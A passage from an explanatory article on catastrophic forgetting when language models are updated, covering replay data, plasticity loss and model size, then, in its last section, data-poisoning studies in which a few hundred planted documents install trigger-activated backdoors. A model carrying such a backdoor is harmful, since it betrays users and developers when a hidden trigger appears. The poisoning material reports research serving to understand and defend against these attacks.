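On arXiv text, replacing 1% of the mixture with old data offsets the extra forgetting from a hundredfold increase in new data. This comparison holds for any model size N, because N cancels out. The individual values are less certain, since rounding in the published exponents could change the middle term by about 20%.

Bethune and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the smaller runs and predicting the larger ones. The average error was 0.73% when they left the largest model and the largest datasets out of the fit, and 0.83% when they left out the two largest of each. These percentages are of the whole loss, so the law predicts forgetting, which is the rise in loss, much less precisely. If the loss is about 3, an error of 0.73% is 0.022, about a fifth of the total rise of 0.109 that the law gives for the largest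 model after 30 million arXiv tokens.

### Is 1% of old data enough?

The constants that Bethune and colleagues report support a more modest claim than their conclusion that 1% of old data is enough to prevent forgetting, because the term E stays at 0.05 or 0.06 whatever the mixture of old and new data. They attribute E to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and so undoes part of the final improvement, even when the model trains only on old data.

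With 1% old data, the formula's middle term falls by 96% for mathematics exercises, 75% for arXiv and 51% for Wikipedia. With 5%, the reduction for arXiv rises to 92%. Old data is least necessary for Wikipedia, because Wikipedia resembles the pretraining data and causes little forgetting anyway.

This is still a large effect for such a small share of old data. In the earlier example with one parameter, training with 1% old data would have settled at θ = 0.99, reducing the old loss only from 0.5 to 0.49. The much better result in real models suggests that most of the forgetting came from parameters drifting in directions that have little effect on the new data's loss, where a small amount of old data is enough to prevent the drift.

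The old data also have to be varied. In one run with 1% old data, the model had seen only about 600,000 old tokens when it reached its best point. But when Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of old text and trained for a long time on a large new dataset, the smallest model saw the same old passages many times and overfitted them, and its loss on other old text rose.

These tests all used at most 30 million new tokens, but continued pretraining often uses thousands of times more. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. For the 560-million-parameter model, the final loss averaged over the three languages was about 3.3 without old data and about 3.0 when old data made up half of each batch. With 25% old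 data, the loss was between these values. Since going from 25% to 50% still helped, 1% would probably have been too little here, but the experiment did not include it.

Training on old data also takes computation. If a model must still see all the new text, training takes 1.33 times as much computation when old data makes up 25% of the mix, and twice as much when it makes up 50%. In the language experiment, adding the first 25% was a better use of computation than a larger model, but raising the share to 50% was not. The right share is hard to know beforehand because it depends on how much the model will forget. *Replay on Demand* (2026) selects training examples from both old and new data according to how much the model could still improve on each. This method did as well as fixed shares or better, and it used more old data as forgetting appeared.

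### A hundred updates in a row

The two laws describe a single update, but a developer who wants to keep a model current has to update it repeatedly. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated more than a decade of such updates in *TiC-LM*, a benchmark built at Apple. They divided text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 114 snapshots dated from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then on about 3 billion tokens from each of the other 113 in turn.

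After each update they measured the loss on every snapshot and subtracted the loss of a reference model trained from scratch on all of them. Zero therefore means as good as the reference model, and negative values are better. The averages over the whole sequence were:

| Method | Older snapshots | Current snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, peak learning rate lowered over time | 0.058 | −0.002 |
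| Half old text | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half old text, peak learning rate lowered over time | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

When the model was updated only on new text, it performed best on the current snapshot and worst on the older ones. Forgetting became large after a few years of updates. Lower learning rates reduced it but did not stop it, and the model's average performance over all snapshots stopped improving as further updates arrived. Using old text for half of each update nearly removed the gap between current and older snapshots. A model updated this way matched a periodically retrained model on old snapshots and beat it on current ones, although retraining used 2.6 times as much computation.

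Tripling the amount of new text in each update also roughly doubled the gap between results on older and current snapshots. When models trained on new text only, the gap was 0.045 in a lower-compute series with about 1 billion new tokens per snapshot, compared with 0.093 at 3 billion. Part of that increase reflects better learning of the current snapshot rather than more forgetting of the old ones.

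Even the worst of these results is much milder than the collapse that follows a long series of direct edits. A gap of 0.082 means the model gave the correct tokens in old pages about 8% less probability than the reference model did. On 22 general tests, the model trained only on new text scored 49.6 at the end, up from 48.5 before the first update.

Training sequences with sharper changes of subject cause more forgetting. In the language experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters continued training from German to Arabic and Japanese. Average forgetting was higher with five languages than with three under most methods, and it was severe without old data. The exception was a method that used old data for half of each batch and moved the parameters most of the way back to their earlier values every 500 batches. With this method, performance on the earlier languages improved.

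### When old material returns

Web snapshots overlap, so a later update can reteach the model something that an earlier one made it forget. Li and colleagues found that models often performed best on a given month's Wikipedia years after training on that month's web snapshot. This happened even when the researchers added no old data, and they suggest that later snapshots still contained the same facts.

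For some subjects, the old material did not recur often enough to prevent forgetting. Models trained only on new text got better at predicting the documentation of NumPy, a programming library from the 1990s and 2000s, until about 2016, then got worse until 2024. Adding old text improved predictions for NumPy but worsened them for PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because much of that text predated the library. Keeping a model's knowledge current sometimes means losing old knowledge, and a fixed share of old text cannot suit both libraries.

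In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They trained each model once on 6 billion tokens of educational web text collected after its knowledge cutoff, the date of its latest pretraining data. Five of the six then did better on questions about news from both before and after the cutoff. Each model's average score over 13 general tests changed by at most one percentage point.

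Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new data were new, and Common Crawl had visited the rest before. Öncel and colleagues argue that web data normally arrive with this overlap, and that it acts as unplanned replay of old material. Their result therefore belongs with those from training on old and new data together, even though every page came from a snapshot later than the cutoff.

With this mixture, more data made little difference. Repeating the experiment with 40 billion tokens, chosen by a less strict quality filter, gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-1B the same scores as with 6 billion, on questions from both before and after the cutoff. OLMo2-1B improved slightly. Learning had already levelled off in the first third of training. The learning rate had more influence. Raising it increased both gains and losses, and at the highest rates losses exceeded gains in two of the models.

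Many individual answers change in ways that the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, OLMo2-7B gained 26.0% of the answers and lost 9.3%. Across 191 combinations of model, data and settings, runs that gained more answers also tended to lose more, with about 0.6 lost for each additional one gained. Öncel and colleagues see this as a trade-off that no configuration avoided.

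Some of the gains and losses may come from guessing, which matters most on true-or-false questions. Suppose a model scores 60% on such questions because it knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest. If it guessed again after an update, 20% of all its answers would change from right to wrong and another 20% from wrong to right. Öncel and colleagues did not correct for this, so the net changes are more reliable than the separate gains and losses.

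### Losing the ability to learn

Repeated updates can also make a model worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This can happen without forgetting, and forgetting can happen without it. Much of the early evidence comes from small networks. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained for a long time on a changing series of tasks gradually lose their ability to learn, and that smaller networks lose it sooner. One of their remedies, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets nearly inactive units.

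Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same decline in language models. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language. They ran up to 48 of these cycles, each with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

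At first, practice on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. The decline started right after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. The changes were small. The largest model's result had improved by just over 1.5% at its best, compared with the first cycle, before it began to worsen. The researchers fitted the starting point of the decline with

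n = 0.000013 · N^0.8269

where N is the number of parameters outside the embedding tables and n is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins. Doubling N multiplies n by about 1.8, so a larger model lasts longer in total but for fewer tokens per parameter.

The formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, for a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare this with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which models with 1 billion parameters became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no consistent sign of this at 2 trillion tokens. Both results agree with the formula, but the 7-billion result is a weak test because any prediction above 2 trillion tokens would also agree with it.

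The six models that Öncel and colleagues updated allow another rough check. OLMo2-7B, pretrained on about 4.2 trillion tokens, is the only one that had not reached its predicted starting point, and it improved most on news from after its cutoff. Llama-3.2-1B, pretrained on up to 9 trillion tokens, had gone furthest past its predicted starting point and was the only one to get worse on that news. The models in between do not consistently follow this pattern, and the model families also differ in their data and design.

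Changing tasks cannot be the whole cause, because three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages. The decline was slower for the model with 27 million parameters, which fell below its first result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the tasks changed. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found growing weights, attention heads that had become very diffuse or very narrow, and layers in which most units were nearly inactive. None of these changes matched the decline in every model, so the cause remains unknown.

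The formula also suggests why the 113 updates in TiC-LM caused no obvious loss of plasticity. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the decline should start at about 4.5 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the longest run used.

### How far the laws reach

Researchers fitted all of these formulas on models much smaller than today's largest. Kalajdzievski's law comes from a single model with 7 billion parameters, so it does not include the effect of model size. The law for plasticity comes from models with at most 314 million parameters, so its prediction for 7 billion is an extrapolation by a factor of 22.

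The held-out tests of Bethune and colleagues' law covered an increase of less than fourfold in model size and tenfold in new data. A model with 500 billion parameters would be about 400 times as large as the biggest one they trained. At that size, an error of only 0.1 in the exponent α would change the middle term of the formula by a factor of 1.8. The same error in β would double that term if new data increased a thousandfold.

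The law also has no term for the amount of pretraining data per parameter. Bethune and colleagues pretrained their models on about 100 tokens per parameter, whereas Llama-3.1-8B was pretrained on almost 1,900. If models trained on more data per parameter have less capacity left for new material, two models of the same size could forget very different amounts.

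## Do larger models forget less?

Experiments have given mixed results on whether larger models forget less. Some found that they do, as one might expect, since a larger network has more parameters in which to store new material. At least one found that larger models forget more, and two recent comparisons found no consistent difference. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies held different things equal when comparing models of different sizes.

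### Early results in both directions

*Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) studied ResNets, which classify images, and transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Large pretrained networks resisted forgetting far better than networks that started from random parameters, and the advantage grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that a network's internal patterns for different inputs become more orthogonal as it grows, which would make gradients overlap less. But as explained earlier, extra dimensions reduce only chance overlap, not the overlap between questions on related subjects.

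Forgetting depends on a network's shape as well as its size. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that width had a surprisingly large effect, and that wide networks forgot less than deeper ones with the same number of parameters. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites earlier work in which size reduced forgetting only in pretrained networks, and in which longer training removed the benefit. It identifies feature learning, or how much a network's internal representations change during training, as a key factor. In a "lazy" network they barely change, so the gradient overlaps stay almost fixed, as in a linear model. On this account, extra width reduces forgetting when it makes training lazier.

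Beyond a certain size, adding parameters may not reduce forgetting any further. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) tested how quickly ResNets with 18 to 101 layers forgot individual training examples. The four networks differed little, except that the largest forgot hard examples more slowly. All four may already have had more parameters than they needed.

For language models, the best-known contrary result is a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues, which found that forgetting got worse with size in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They suggest that the larger models may have had more to lose because they performed better to begin with. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports the same finding when it cites the study, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, list it among studies in which forgetting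 decreases with size.

### One pair of models, three answers

The method of comparison matters a lot. In a hypothetical example, a researcher trains a small and a large model on the same new task and tests both on old and new material.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Old score at the start | 60 | 80 |
| Old score after 100 steps | 54 | 72 |
| New score after 100 steps | 60 | 75 |
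| Old score when the new score reaches 75 | 45 | 72 |

Whether the larger model forgets less depends on the measure. After 100 steps, the small model has lost 6 points and the large one 8, so the larger model forgets more in absolute terms. Each has lost 10% of its starting score, so size makes no difference in relative terms. But the small model has learned less of the new task in those 100 steps. By the time it matches the large model's score of 75 on that task, it has lost 15 points, compared with the large model's 8, so the larger model forgets less when both have reached the same new-task score.

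A researcher could also match the starting scores by using a copy of the large model from earlier in its pretraining, when its old score was 60. If that copy lost 4 points in 100 steps, the larger model would again forget less. But the two models would then differ in training length as well as size.

Each of these comparisons suits a different purpose. A developer with a fixed dataset needs the comparison after a fixed number of steps, while one who must reach a certain level on a new task needs the comparison at equal new scores. A user may care only about the final old score, which is higher for the large model throughout the table.

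### The same amount of new text

Han and colleagues trained all their models on the same 40 million tokens of Korean. Within the Pythia family, whose members share the same pretraining text, forgetting fell steeply with size:

| Model | New tokens per parameter | Rise in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.247 | 1.448 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.099 | 0.664 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.028 | 0.473 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.0058 | 0.109 |
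| Pythia-12B | 0.0034 | 0.101 |

The largest model also received about 70 times less new text per parameter than the smallest. Han and colleagues therefore argue that the big models forgot little because they had seen so little Korean for their size. As a check, they ran the two largest models on to 160 million tokens. Between 40 and 160 million tokens, the rise in old loss grew from 0.238 to 0.305 in the 6.9-billion model and from 0.044 to 0.076 in the 12-billion one. (These runs used other learning-rate settings, so their values at 40 million tokens differ from those in the table.)

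Their figures allow a rough comparison at a similar number of new tokens per parameter. At 160 million tokens, Pythia-6.9B had seen 0.023 new tokens per parameter, close to the 0.028 for Pythia-1.4B in the table. Its loss on the old data had risen by 0.305, about a third less than the smaller model's 0.473. This suggests that size itself helped, but the two runs were at different stages of their learning-rate schedules. The gap is also far smaller than it appears from the table alone.

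Model family also had a large effect. After training on the same Korean text, loss on the old data rose by 1.137 in OLMo-2-1B but 0.361 in TinyLlama-1.1B. Per-token losses are only roughly comparable between families, because each family tokenizes text differently. Even so, a threefold difference between models of nearly equal size is a reason not to infer the effect of size from models of different families.

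### The same score on the new task

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much old ability a model loses in reaching a given score on a new task. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on chemistry questions. They measured old ability using six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions.

A badly chosen learning rate could make any model look prone to forgetting, so the researchers trained each size many times with different learning rates, batch sizes and run lengths. They selected only the runs close to the Pareto frontier, where no run does better on the new task without doing worse on the old ones, and fitted a curve to them.

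The larger models started with better scores on the old tasks, but the trade-off had the same form at all three sizes. Every model lost a substantial part of its old performance in reaching high accuracy in chemistry. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't remove the problem, but weaker evidence that size has no effect, because the largest model was less than five times as big as the smallest, and the comparison covers one new task and depends on the shape of fitted curves.

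### The same data, judged against each model's own start

Thede and colleagues tested the largest models in any of these comparisons. They trained seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, ranging from 4 to 80 billion parameters, for one epoch on legal or medical data, with the same settings for all. They used 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 126,000 for preference training (DPO). They expressed each drop in score as a percentage of that model's score before the update.

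When they grouped the models into small (4 billion), medium (8 to 14 billion) and large (70 or 80 billion), they found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across abilities. The clearest exception was citing sources, where smaller models lost more. In the more detailed results, small and medium models also lost the most mathematical ability and completeness in their answers, and showed the largest increase in refusing requests that lacked some detail. They saw no clear effect of size on changes in programming, reasoning or performance in other languages.

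In every size pattern they describe for a particular ability, smaller models lose more. The overall result is therefore closer to "size helps preserve some abilities" than to "size is irrelevant".

The grouping may also hide part of the effect. The size groups contain different model families, which differed greatly in how much they forgot. Gemma 3, for example, has no model near 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 has none at 4 billion. One of the large models, Qwen 3 Next 80B, is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so its size is not directly comparable with the others'.

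The recent comparisons, together with the one by Marek and colleagues described next, differ mainly in what they held equal:

| Study | Parameters | Held equal | Forgetting in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 160 million to 12 billion | Amount of new text | Much lower |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 to 14 billion | Score on the new task | Same trade-off |
| Thede and colleagues | 4 to 80 billion | Data and settings, with losses relative to the start | No consistent trend |
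| Marek and colleagues | Mostly up to 46 million | Loss on old text before the update, loss on new text after it | Lower |

### How much a model can hold

Marek and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how much unused capacity a model has, and that size matters because it determines total capacity. They rely on earlier estimates that a transformer language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. Pretraining that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation takes roughly 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run train a smaller one for much longer, in some cases on 60,000 tokens per parameter.

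Their main demonstration uses a model with 6 million parameters. Its capacity is

6,000,000 × 2 to 4 bits = 12 to 24 million bits

or 1.5 to 3 megabytes, about as much as one phone photograph. The researchers pretrained one version on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 120 million tokens, and another on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter. Even the shorter text contains 5 to 10 tokens for every bit of capacity, so neither version could store its training text word for word. A model of this size can keep only the regularities that help most in predicting text. With longer training, it uses more of its capacity for them.

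The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated themselves. The version with 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The version with 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English, and the strength of the penalty determined the trade-off between the two.

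Another experiment supports the claim that the long-trained model had run out of capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of this kind on English and Spanish together until they stopped improving, and these models could not reach a low loss in both languages either. Joint training did not solve the problem for these models, although it had for McCloskey and Cohen's network in 1989.

### Equal starting loss

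Of the two versions of the 6-million-parameter model, the one with less pretraining started out worse at English, so it had less to lose. Marek and colleagues therefore pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss on English. They then fine-tuned each one on Spanish until it reached a fixed loss or had trained for 100 epochs. The larger models forgot less English.

With a weak penalty on changes to old predictions, every model reached the Spanish target but forgot a great deal. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small models and those with long pretraining did not reach the target.

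The researchers again found that larger models forgot less at equal starting loss when the old data was English web text and the new data was mathematics. Here they measured forgetting as lost pretraining, so a value of 90% means that the updated model predicts old text only as well as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. Adding the penalty reduced forgetting far more than using a larger model did.

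However, matching the starting loss does not isolate the effect of size. A larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so it starts the update with more parameters and fewer pretraining tokens per parameter. Both differences should leave it with more free capacity. A separate series isolated the second difference by varying only the length of pretraining at a fixed size of 6 million parameters, and longer pretraining led to more forgetting.

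The capacity argument can be written as a lower limit on what an update must overwrite:

bits overwritten ≥ bits in use + bits needed for the new material − capacity

Suppose a model has a capacity of 20 million bits and the new material needs 3 million. If the model already uses 10 million, it can keep everything, but if it uses 19 million, it must lose at least 2 million to make room. The new material needs fewer bits if it shares structure with the old, as two European languages do.

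This is only a minimum, and a model with half its capacity unused can still forget a great deal through overlapping gradients. Marek and colleagues also inferred how full a model was from its size and pretraining loss, without measuring the bits in use. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters.

Their result seems to contradict that of Ramasesh and colleagues, who found that more pretraining data made networks more resistant to forgetting. Both could be true at different stages of pretraining. Early pretraining gives a network general structure that new examples fit into easily, as McRae and Hetherington found in the 1990s. Once the network has learned most of what it can hold, further pretraining may mainly use up its remaining capacity. None of these studies followed one large model through both stages, so this is only a possible explanation.

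### Full, or fragile?

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) explain the harm from long pretraining differently. They argue that a model grows more sensitive as pretraining continues, so a parameter change of the same size does more damage, whether it comes from fine-tuning or another modification. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, an effect they call catastrophic overtraining.

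For a small change of length d, the damage near an optimum is roughly

rise in old loss ≈ ½ · s · d²

where s is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the change. Take a model with an old loss of 2.50 and a curvature of 10. An update of length 0.1 raises its loss by 0.05, to 2.55. Suppose that further pretraining lowers the loss to 2.45 but raises the curvature to 40. The same update now adds 0.20 and brings the loss to 2.65, so the model that was better before the update is worse after it.

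One of Marek and colleagues' own experiments suggests that capacity cannot be the only cause. They pretrained 6-million-parameter models at different learning rates until all reached a loss of 3.2 on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. The models pretrained at a high learning rate forgot less, both with and without a penalty on changes to old predictions. Yet all the models were equally full by the researchers' two indicators, size and pretraining loss. They cite earlier work in which high learning rates led to regions where the loss has lower curvature, which fits the sensitivity account. However, the runs may have needed different amounts of text to reach the same loss, so the learning rate may not have been the only difference.

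Later work has pursued both explanations. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Springer and co-authors try to reduce the problem during pretraining. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues link the OLMo result to a gradual loss of the ability to learn.

The two explanations make different predictions in at least three situations:

- **An update that contains little information.** Teaching a model to answer in capital letters takes very few bits, so even a nearly full model should be able to learn it without losing anything. If sensitivity is the cause, the damage depends on how far and in which directions the parameters move, and a simple lesson can still do harm.
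- **Random changes to the parameters.** Noise adds nothing that the model has to store, so the lower limit on overwriting does not apply. The sensitivity account predicts that the same amount of noise does more damage after longer pretraining.
- **Very careful training.** Training that avoids the sensitive directions could in principle prevent nearly all the damage due to sensitivity. No training method can prevent the loss if the old and new material do not fit together.

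In Marek and colleagues' runs with a strong penalty, the small and long-trained models could not both keep their English and reach the Spanish target, as the capacity account predicts. But the runs ended after 100 epochs, so a model that was only learning slowly would also have failed. The joint training on English and Spanish is stronger evidence because it involved no update.

Both explanations may be right, but for different models. The 6-million-parameter model was trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B was trained on no more than about 3,000, so OLMo-1B may have become fragile well before it ran out of capacity.

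### When size and data grow together

Developers usually train larger models on more text. If model size and pretraining text both double, the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, so the larger model should be about as full as the smaller one but have twice as many free bits. On the capacity account, this protects it against an update of fixed size but not against one that grows in proportion to the model. For example, a model with a capacity of 20 million bits that already uses 18 million must lose at least 1 million to absorb 3 million bits of new material. A model twice the size and equally full has 4 million bits free, so it can absorb the same update without losing anything. If the update also doubles, to 6 million bits, the larger model must overwrite at least 2 million, the same share of its capacity as in the smaller model.

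The scaling law of Bethune and colleagues is somewhat more favourable to large models. They pretrained all their models on about 100 tokens per parameter, so pretraining data grew with model size. With their constants for arXiv papers, doubling both model size and the amount of new text multiplies the part of forgetting that depends on them by 2^(0.30 − 0.74), or about 0.74. Larger models therefore forgot less even when the amount of new text grew in proportion to model size, at least up to 1.27 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

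Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied a related problem, in which early training makes a network worse at learning from later data. They trained small image classifiers first on images with random labels, then on images with mostly correct labels. The early training permanently harmed the smallest networks but had almost no effect on the largest. The units most active on the early data overlapped less with those most active on the later data in the large networks than in the small ones, so the later learning in the large networks seems to have used other parts of the network.

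With language models, the advantage of size was no longer clear. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models. Some models spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and others on English. All then trained on a mixture that was 75% English. At all three sizes, the models that started on other material ended with a clearly higher loss on English than those that started on English. Harwani and Zheng conclude that a larger model still lacks capacity if its training data grow with it.

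Harwani and Zheng's training figures allow a simpler explanation. Their models processed only 1.4 to 2.9 bytes of text per parameter, which is less than one ordinary token. They are unlikely to have run out of capacity, since Marek and colleagues' model still had plenty left after 20 tokens per parameter. By the end, the models that started on English had also seen 2.3 times as much English as the others. Part of the gap may therefore reflect less training on English, although Harwani and Zheng consider each phase long enough for the models to converge.

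In many recent models, the amount of pretraining data has grown faster than the number of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B was pretrained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, a ratio between those of the two versions of Marek and colleagues' small model and close to the range in which OLMo-1B became harder to fine-tune. If a developer keeps the model at 8 billion parameters and pretrains the next version on several times as much text, both the capacity account and the sensitivity account predict that updates will damage the new version more easily, even if it is better at everything before the first update.

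## Does a larger dataset dilute a small harmful part?

If a model's training data contains 250 harmful documents and the rest of the data grows twentyfold, their share falls to about a twentieth of what it was. This seems to reduce their effect on the model's general quality, but it does much less to reduce their effect when they teach the model a specific response to rare circumstances.

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of such documents, often to create a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests do not reveal this behaviour because they do not contain the trigger.

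### The same number at every size

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the percentage or the number of planted documents. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, scattering 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce meaningless text after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

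The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size.

The planted documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

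The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which this is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The main runs used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives these shares:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

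These results alone place the required number of documents between 100 and 250, so they can't rule out that it doubled from the smallest model to the largest. The training curves give finer evidence, because in the runs with 500 documents, models of all sizes began to respond to the trigger after training on a similar number of these documents.

Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the number of planted documents still determined whether the backdoor worked. They also resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. The share of planted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success again depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen.

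### Why the number can matter more than the share

Gradient overlap may explain this. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so its gradients should overlap little with those of the triggered response and do little to correct it. The planted documents all push the response in the same direction, so their effects add up.

A simple calculation shows when this makes the share irrelevant. Suppose that each planted document closes 1% of the remaining gap between the model's current response to the trigger and the planted one. The clean text between two planted documents may then undo a fraction of what the model has learned:

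| Fraction undone between planted documents | Learned after 100 documents | Learned after 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 61% | 85% |
| 2% | 32% | 34% |

If clean text undoes none of what a model learns from planted documents, only the number of planted documents matters. If twenty times as much clean text raises the share of that learning lost between one planted document and the next from 0.1% to 2%, dilution works well, and adding planted documents at the same spacing barely strengthens their effect. The results of Souly and colleagues therefore suggest that clean text undid little between planted documents, or that larger models made up for the loss by learning faster.

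### How clean training weakens a backdoor

Further training on clean text does eventually undo some of the learning. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. Although it had worked almost every time at the start, it weakened at different rates depending on how the planted examples had been mixed in. The researchers could not identify why some versions lasted longer. In one series the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the clean training weakened the backdoor by about the same amount.

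They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When the planted examples came at the start of training, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero.

Examples that contradict the planted behaviour can weaken it much faster. In a version of GPT-3.5-turbo with the German backdoor, training on 100 German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they made German answers less likely in general, so their gradients probably overlapped with those for the triggered response. A developer who doesn't know the planted behaviour cannot easily choose such examples.

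### Fine-tuning and more complex behaviour

The number of planted examples also dominated in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 planted examples. The formula they fitted to these runs is

success = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

where n is the size of the dataset and m the number of planted examples. According to this formula, a hundredfold increase in n, from 1,000 to 100,000, raises the m needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The formula is less reliable for m itself. It gives 32 to 37, below the numbers the runs needed, perhaps because the published constant 0.9 is rounded. The researchers also warn that many other formulas would fit the same data.

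The required number depends on the learning rate. With 1,000 examples in total, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value. It probably also depends on what the model has to learn. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex behaviour after the usual later stages of training. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents left only a weak effect.

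Harmful data can also change a model's behaviour without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports how often models preferred an option that planted text favoured. In a model with 65 million parameters, the preference rose by 18.6 percentage points when planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, and by 3.0 points at 0.001%. A hundredfold dilution reduced the effect only about sixfold. At a fixed share of planted text, the shift was roughly the same in larger models, but they kept less of it after supervised fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40%, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%.

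Souly and colleagues' result for 250 documents applies to a simple, triggered behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic later training.

### When clean data strengthens the effect

Clean data can make planted examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples that were indirectly linked to answering in German, all of which mentioned a particular name. On their own, these examples had no visible effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name, and never when it did not. Training on the 5,000 examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the longer training was not the cause.

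Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. In the planted examples, the task and the name always occur together, so either could account for the German. The task is the stronger feature, and attributing the German to it requires a smaller change to the model. But questions in an ordinary conversation don't involve that task, so the German never appears there. Clean examples of the task show that it does not go with German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In this model, the fraction of the trait that appears in response to the name is

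L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the planted one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the penalties on attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With 5,000 planted examples and the values the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

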